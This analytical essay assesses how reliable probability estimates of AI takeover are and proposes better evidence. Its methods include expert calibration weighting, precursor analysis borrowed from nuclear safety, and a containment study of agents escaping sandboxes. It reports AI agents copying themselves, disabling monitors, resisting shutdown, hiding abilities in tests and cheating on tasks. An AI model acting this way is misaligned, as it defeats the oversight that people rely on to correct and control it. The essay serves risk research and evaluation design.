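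Lauro Langosco's *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that the implications of uncertainty depend on what normally happens when people make mistakes. Commercial flights usually survive a mistake because several things have to go wrong at once to cause a crash. New computer programs usually fail at first, and fixing one bug often leaves another that can crash the program by itself. If building superhuman AI is like writing a new program, not understanding it is a reason for pessimism. One commenter replied that calling AI a "default-failure" case already assumes the model that sceptics reject. That objection is right, but the assumption that AI resembles aviation needs just as much defence.

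Some forecasters have already adjusted for their own doubts. Langosco describes someone whose model of AI development gives a 99% chance of doom, but who states 90% because the model could be wrong. Applying the formula to the 90% would count the same doubt twice. Readers can avoid this only if forecasters explain which doubts their number already includes, which is another reason to score Source.

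Readers can't treat the grade as the probability that the reasoning is sound, because some of the points are for asking about the right event. Low scores for Method, Empirical basis and Validation are reasons to doubt the reasoning, but no rule converts them into a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. The revised 1.3% therefore relies on two more guesses than the original 0.38%. Under the weak-link rule, it can get a lower grade even if it is a better guide to what to believe.

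### Ranking dangers

Ranking dangers requires only a rough estimate of each one's size. Even if either revised AI figure were a thousand times too high, AI would still rank above a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting Earth this century, which has a 0.001% chance. Ranking AI against nuclear war or pandemics is much less secure, because their estimates are closer to those for AI and also rest partly on judgement.

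Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports figures from a new project in which AI systems forecast disasters. The forecasts give a less than 5% chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 and an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, so AI could account for more than half of the total or hardly any of it. Harford worries that AI is distracting people from other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

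An estimate graded 0.3 or 0.4 can be good enough for ranking risks if the estimates it is compared with are graded no higher and the gap between them is large. It should also score at least 2 for Fit, since a ranking is meaningless if one number measures deaths and another measures lost passwords. Even a correct ranking doesn't show where money would do the most good, because that also depends on how easily each risk can be reduced. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, doesn't cover that question.

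Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers help even with setting priorities, because officials turn them back into vague feelings. For example, Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

### Justifying a costly restriction

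A restriction needs much better evidence when the case for it depends on the exact probability. Suppose a licensing law would cut the risk of takeover by a tenth, and officials think it is justified if the cut is at least 0.1 percentage points. The risk must then be at least 1%. The revised estimates of 1.3% and 16.2% both meet that threshold. But if the low estimate's fallback is 3% instead of 5%, the revised figure is 0.9% and the law is no longer justified. Both fallbacks are guesses, and the choice between them could decide whether the government restricts people's freedom.

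A reasonable minimum for such a decision would be a 3 for Source, so that the people it burdens can examine the reasons, and a 2 for Empirical basis on whichever factor decides the result. No takeover estimate from an individual, a survey, a tournament or Carlsmith's chain meets both. The law's assumed effect on the risk would also need evidence.

Someone who rejects the law on these grounds is still making a choice that could go badly wrong. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower the probability at which we should take it seriously. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage its seals, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price concludes that anyone who dismisses the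 danger from AI has to meet an extremely high standard of proof.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay mainly about people misusing AI, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the burden of proof on those who propose intervention. They argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal democratic process, and that the bar rises with each of these features. They would rather governments invested in resilience, for example by improving hospitals' computer security.

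Both sides want the strongest protection against the worse mistake but disagree about which mistake is worse. Price notes that criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and someone who values liberty could make the same argument against restricting innocent developers. Extinction is clearly worse than an unnecessary licence, and governments can repeal a law. But emergency powers can last, and it is fair to ask how likely extinction is.

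Price considers the objection that his principle would let any wild claim stop anything, and replies that claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This reply relies on the weak numbers in dispute. His argument shows that governments should investigate the danger, but not that they should adopt any particular restriction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that experts' alarm is enough to trigger the precautionary principle in international law, which allows action without scientific certainty. But their alarm doesn't show which action would help either.

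Governments sometimes make grave decisions with poor probability estimates. When American officials debated in 2011 whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, estimates ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that such a range can always be condensed into a single number. Someone who must act immediately can use that number, however uncertain it is.

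Someone who can wait before acting also needs to know how much the probability might change. In a separate paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser divide analysts' confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how far new information could move the estimate. If good evidence is likely to arrive within a year, a temporary or reversible measure may be better than a permanent one, though this option is less attractive if the danger could also arrive within that year.

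Rules that produce evidence have wider support. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise Narayanan and Kapoor for wanting governments to remain noncommittal. They argue that demanding strong evidence before requiring companies to be transparent is self-defeating, because companies hold much of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor also supported "evidence-seeking policies" in their 2025 essay, including whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents. These rules are far less burdensome than a ban and would be useful whether the risk is 0.38% or 25%, so a weak estimate is enough to justify them.

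### Choosing what to research

Research can be justified with a lower pedigree score than any other policy response, and a low score can even be a reason to do it. Premises in the danger zone, such as Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, are the obvious candidates, if research could improve the evidence on them.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes making such a choice. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, asked him to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers agreed partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He adds that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

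The 0.1 is a guess with no visible support. If it is a thousand times too high, the work would still save about 8,000 lives in expectation, enough to justify paying a few mathematicians. But the calculation can't show that mathematics is the best use of their time, and Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

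## What stronger evidence would look like

Source is the cheapest score to raise, because it rewards a clear question and visible reasoning and needs no new facts about AI. A forecaster could publish a short form with each probability, as in this invented example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die |
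| Deadline | End of 2050 |
| Conditions | None; the figure allows for the chance that nobody builds such AI |
| Probability | 8% |
| Reasoning | Five steps, with a probability and a reason for each |
| Doubts already included | The steps multiply to 12%; lowered to 8% because the breakdown may be wrong |
| Unpublished evidence | Test results at the forecaster's company; 6% without them |
| Other estimates seen first | The 2022 tournament's medians |
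| Interests | Works for an AI company and owns shares in it |

The row on doubts would stop readers from discounting the same number twice. The row on other estimates would have shown that Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% was partly a concession to his colleagues. Dario Amodei's 10–25% scored 1 for Source, but a completed form could raise that score to 3 or 4 even if the range stayed the same.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) already asks assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, and it supplies a workbook for doing so. It points out that nobody can check how far safety claims extend if they rest on undocumented assumptions.

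### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Surveys usually count every expert equally. Cooke's classical model, which the risk researcher Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

The analyst first writes *calibration questions* from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a central estimate and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The experts use the same format to answer the real questions, whose answers nobody knows.

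The analyst then works out how likely each expert's misses would be if the ranges were as reliable as the expert claimed. With ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the ranges. According to Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, three or more would do so only 7% of the time, so on this simplified test an expert with three misses gets an accuracy score of 0.07. (The full test also looks at how often the true values fall above and below the central estimates.)

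An expert could avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ranges, so an information score rewards narrow ones. The analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy score by their information score and weights the experts in proportion to the result, giving no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cutoff.

Suppose three experts have predicted the results of ten past tests of AI models and now estimate how often the next model will break the rules. The cutoff is 0.05.

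| Expert | Misses | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 5% |
| B | 3 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.105 | 0.14 | 12% |
| C | 5 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.006 | 0 | 40% |

The weighted estimate is 0.86 × 5% + 0.14 × 12%, or about 6%, while a plain average would be 19%. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges but gets no weight. In real studies, accuracy scores vary far more than information scores, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. The full model also combines the experts' whole ranges, not just their central estimates.

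In one study, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species do in the North American Great Lakes. Their accuracy scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. A weighted combination of their estimates, which gave all the weight to two of the nine, scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the equal-weight combination.

Colson and Cooke also examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. All of the roughly 320 experts were established in their fields, but only 87 had accuracy scores above 0.05. When analysts set the weights using some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies. That is a good record, but Cooke is reporting on his own method, and researchers could not check any of the 33 studies' answers to the real questions against later observations.

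The model needs quantities with a true value, such as a rate of misbehaviour, so it can't directly grade a probability for a single event like takeover, but it could improve the numbers that go into one. The calibration questions would have to be about AI, because experts do no better than other people on general knowledge questions, and their scores on those questions don't predict how well they do in their own field. Colson and Cooke pass on a warning that nobody may have predictive skill when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, as a takeover would. The model could raise a takeover estimate's Method score from 2 to 3, but not to 4.

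### Engineering methods

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace estimate rare failures by tracing the ways a system could fail and giving each step a probability. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt this approach to AI. An assessor traces how a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can reach could each lead to harm. The assessor then places the likelihood and severity of each harm in bands that can each span a factor of ten, and a report card combines the results.

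Probability bands suit an event that has never happened better than a precise figure like Pilditch's 5.32%. Wisakanto and colleagues include loss of human control among the dangers an assessment should cover, but they provide a procedure, not a probability of takeover. If an assessor fills in the workbook with guesses, the result will be well documented but still a guess.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, have tried their method on one danger, criminals and governments using AI for cyberattacks. For each kind of attack they calculate:

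expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a made-up example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the total would be $60 million. To connect these factors to evidence, the researchers ask experts to estimate each value, assuming an AI model can solve test problems up to a given difficulty.

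*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of attack. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on one of them in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates at a larger scale. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

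They also tested a reviewer by changing three of the 12 probabilities he was checking and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. One reviewer is a tiny sample, but anyone could use the same test to check whether reviewers of AI estimates are paying attention.

Murray and colleagues believe their method would work for loss of control but haven't tested it there in depth. The method first estimates the damage without AI and then how much AI adds, which is a problem because an AI takeover has no such baseline. They also point out that if models hide their abilities during testing, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Besides causing error, as it would in a study of cyberattacks, this hiding is part of the behaviour that people fear in a takeover.

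The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced AI to model risk with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what those methods are. Both engineering approaches would therefore score 2 for Method today, and could score 3 once people had compared enough of their predictions with events.

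Forecasters could already report their uncertainty more fully. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes five levels of reporting, from naming only the worst case to publishing a family of curves that show how likely each level of harm is and how confident anyone can be in those likelihoods.

### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators estimate the rate of accidents that almost never happen by studying *precursors*, events that could have led to an accident if something else had also gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979. As Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains, analysts take an event such as a loss of outside power and place it on a diagram of everything that could happen next. They then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. In simplified form:

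estimated accident rate = sum of those chances / years of operation

Suppose reactors have run for a combined 1,000 years with no accidents and five precursors. Four of the precursors had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming an accident, and one had a one-in-100 chance. Dividing the sum of these probabilities, 0.014, by 1,000 years gives an estimated rate of 1.4 accidents per 100,000 years of operation.

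For the commission's first report, analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 years of reactor operation. The estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 for 1980–81, after the Three Mile Island accident had forced many changes. With about 100 reactors, the older rate would mean an accident roughly every four years, and the newer rate would mean one roughly every 60 years. American power reactors have had no such accident since 1979, which fits the newer rate much better. But Sattison warns against inferring a long-term trend from the programme's reports, because analysts kept changing their models and selection rules.

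A raw count of near misses is a poor measure of danger. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years, but two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The programme counts an equipment fault as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by as little as one in a million.

A near miss for AI takeover would be an event in which an AI system tried to gain or keep power that nobody had given it, and would have come closer to lasting control if another safeguard had failed. Copying itself to an outside server, disabling a monitor or resisting a shutdown would qualify. Taking a password to finish a test would be a much weaker precursor, though far easier to count. Blocked attempts should be included because they show what the system would have done without the barrier.

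Few published records have enough detail for this. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates the chance that an AI agent tries to break its limits from the chance that its surroundings let it succeed:

chance of escape per attempt = chance of trying × chance that the barrier fails

An escape rate of 1% could come from an agent that tries to escape 1% of the time and meets no barrier, or from one that tries half the time against a barrier that holds 98% of the time. The second agent is far more worrying, but both would get the same score on a test that counts only successful escapes.

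How often an agent gives up also matters. Suppose that on each attempt it has a chance *s* of finishing the task within the rules, *g* of stopping safely and *e* of escaping. If these chances stay constant, the probability that it escapes within *K* attempts is:

e / (s + g + e) × [1 − (1 − s − g − e)^K]

If *s* and *e* are both 1% and the agent never stops, it has a 43% chance of escaping within 100 attempts. If it stops safely on 10% of attempts, its chance of escaping falls to 8%. Real agents also seem to cheat less when they can stop. On one set of impossible coding tasks that Bouke cites, giving the model the option to abort reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

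Bouke checked 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. Of the evaluations, 87 recorded some kind of rule-breaking and 26 recorded safe stopping as a separate result, but only 20 did both. None reported everything needed to estimate the probabilities in the formula. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's environment had let it do something outside its limits. That share may be high partly because companies have less reason to announce attempts that their security stopped.

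American nuclear plants must by law report safety failures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every plant, so a missing report is easy to notice. Bouke notes that a United Nations scientific panel has called for AI incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. Sattison's requirements for a precursor programme would also apply to AI, including a recognised authority in charge, rules that stay the same from year to year, and a way to overcome companies' fear of punishment and of losing trade secrets.

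Good incident data could score 3 for Empirical basis and 2 for Fit, where Anthropic's sandbox test scored 1. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) could help researchers choose what to record. It divides the risk into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and lists 13 aspects across the three. A test that covered all three would resemble a takeover more closely than a count of stolen passwords does.

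The rest of the diagram is the harder problem. Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise depends on how often a society would fail to regain control from an AI system, and nobody knows that rate, whereas nuclear engineers know how often pumps and emergency generators fail. Researchers already run control tests in which one team tries to make an AI system escape and another tries to stop it. Tests that covered whole networks and lasted for days could supply some indirect evidence and raise the premise's Empirical basis score from 0 to 2, though a computer network is much simpler than a society.

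### Forecasting models before their release

Medical researchers register what a trial will measure before it begins, so that they can't choose the most flattering result afterwards. AI forecasters could similarly file predictions with a third party about models that nobody outside the developer has tested, before an independent laboratory tests them. Anyone could then compare the predictions with the results. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions about how much AI helps people in cybersecurity experiments.

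Misbehaviour would have been hard to forecast in 2026. Anyone who expected Claude Mythos 5.2 to behave like Mythos 5 in Anthropic's weakened sandbox would have predicted about 39% and been wrong by 36 percentage points. Forecasters should at least beat a no-change rule like this one, but the typical participant in the 2022 tournament did not.

Many forecasts can provide only a few independent checks, as with the answers of the 241 language models. If forecasters predict 12 test results for each of five new models, and their errors for any one model have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 forecasts provide only about as much evidence as nine independent ones. Using different kinds of tests and models from several developers would help more than adding tests of the same kind.

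A laboratory would have to keep the test scenarios secret, or developers could train their models to pass them. Some predictions should also cover misbehaviour in ordinary use, because models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A few years of good forecasts would raise Validation for a takeover estimate from 1 to 2, but only if the same people made both.

### Questions that would change both sides' minds

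Accurate forecasts of misbehaviour won't settle much if they don't change what worried and sceptical people conclude about the risk. In April and May 2023, the 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its 2022 tournament worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. The worried group put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

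According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither side moved much towards the other during the project. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides, about 20 percentage points, by only one point.

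Even when the answer to a question would change both sides' estimates, it can widen the gap between them. Suppose the worried group gives some finding a 60% chance and would go from 20% to 26% if it appeared, or to 11% if it didn't. The sceptics give it a 10% chance and would go from 0.12% to 0.5% or 0.08%. (Each group's two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to its present one.) If the finding doesn't appear, the gap shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 11. If it does, the sceptics' estimate roughly quadruples, but the gap grows to more than 25 points. The ratio between the estimates would fall from about 170 to about 50, so whether the two sides have come closer depends on whether one measures the difference or the ratio.

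The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon a disaster could happen and how severe it would be.

The study has since appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). Its result did not end the argument, but the method is worth keeping because people who write down beforehand how a finding would change their estimates can't decide afterwards that it never mattered.

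### Review by people who dislike the answer

A favourable review of an estimate is stronger evidence when the reviewer would have preferred a different number. Since the 1992 analyses, the companies that run American nuclear plants have reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's precursor studies before publication. They would prefer lower risk estimates, so they have a reason to look for exaggeration, and they know their equipment well enough to find it.

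For an AI estimate, the reviewers could include the developer, a researcher who thinks the danger is negligible and one who thinks disaster is likely. They should approve the question and the method before anyone sees a result, and the authors should publish any objections they can't answer. An estimate that scores 1 for Peer acceptance because few people have examined it could reach 2 in this way. It could reach 3 if most critics agreed that the number follows from the evidence.

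Reviewers need to look at the work itself, because reputation is a poor guide. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which the experts rated one another. The ratings matched the experts' years of experience and publications but not their accuracy.

### How high can the scores go?

Some scores can't reach 4 before a takeover happens, however hard researchers work. These seem to be the highest attainable scores for a probability of takeover, beside those of the 2022 tournament:

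| Criterion | Tournament | Attainable | What prevents a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 | 4 | Nothing |
| Method | 2–3 | 3 | No record on questions similar enough to takeover |
| Empirical basis | 1 | 2 | No field data on society regaining control |
| Peer acceptance | 2 | 3 | Rival schools may never agree completely |
| Fit to the event | 2 | 4 | Nothing |
| Validation | 1 | 3 | No earlier takeovers to check against |
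| Total out of 24 | 11–12 | 19 | |
| Grade | 0.5 | 0.8 | |

Forecasters could earn full marks for Source and Fit immediately, but a Validation score of 3 would take many years. Empirical basis could rise to 3 if people lost control of an AI system on a large scale and then recovered it, though that would be an undesirable way to improve the evidence.

### One feasible study

A study of *containment* would address the weakest part of Carlsmith's chain by measuring how reliably people can stop an AI agent that has gone beyond its limits. It could run for two years and cover the next ten major models from at least four developers.

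An independent laboratory would give each model 200 long tasks on an isolated copy of a company's network, including some that would be impossible to finish within the rules. The laboratory would record every attempt to cross a boundary, whether the barrier held, and whether the agent stopped by itself. If an agent got out of its assigned area, a security team that didn't know when to expect an escape would try to find it and shut it down. An escape would count as uncontained if the agent was still running after 24 hours.

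The study would recruit forty forecasters, half of them worried about takeover and half sceptical. Before it began, both groups would approve the tests and write down how much each possible result would change their probability of takeover by 2050. Before each model's release, the forecasters would register a central estimate and a 90% range for each result. The first five models would be used as calibration questions to set Cooke's weights, and the other five to test whether the weights improved the forecasts.

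Even if agents escaped 200 times and the team caught them every time, the true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as 1.5%. A future model might also be much better at hiding.

The study would produce two numbers, each with its own profile as evidence about takeover by misaligned AI:

| Criterion | Rate of uncontained escapes | Panel's probability of takeover by 2050 | Reason |
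|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 4 | 4 | Full records, reasoning and interests published |
| Method | 3 | 2 | Cooke's weights suit measurable rates; experts would dispute the step from there to takeover |
| Empirical basis | 3–4 | 1 | Direct measurements of escapes; educated guesses about society |
| Peer acceptance | 3 | 2 | Critics approve the tests in advance but may reject the panel's conclusion |
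| Fit to the event | 2 | 4 | Escape on one network is related to takeover but much smaller |
| Validation | 2 | 1–2 | Registered forecasts check a limited range of cases |
| Total out of 24 | 17–18 | 14–15 | |
| Grade | 0.7–0.8 | 0.6 | |

The panel's probability would be only slightly better supported than the tournament's, mostly because the panel would be asked a better question. The escape rate would be much better supported, and a company or government could use it to decide whether to give a model access to an important network without first agreeing on the probability of takeover.
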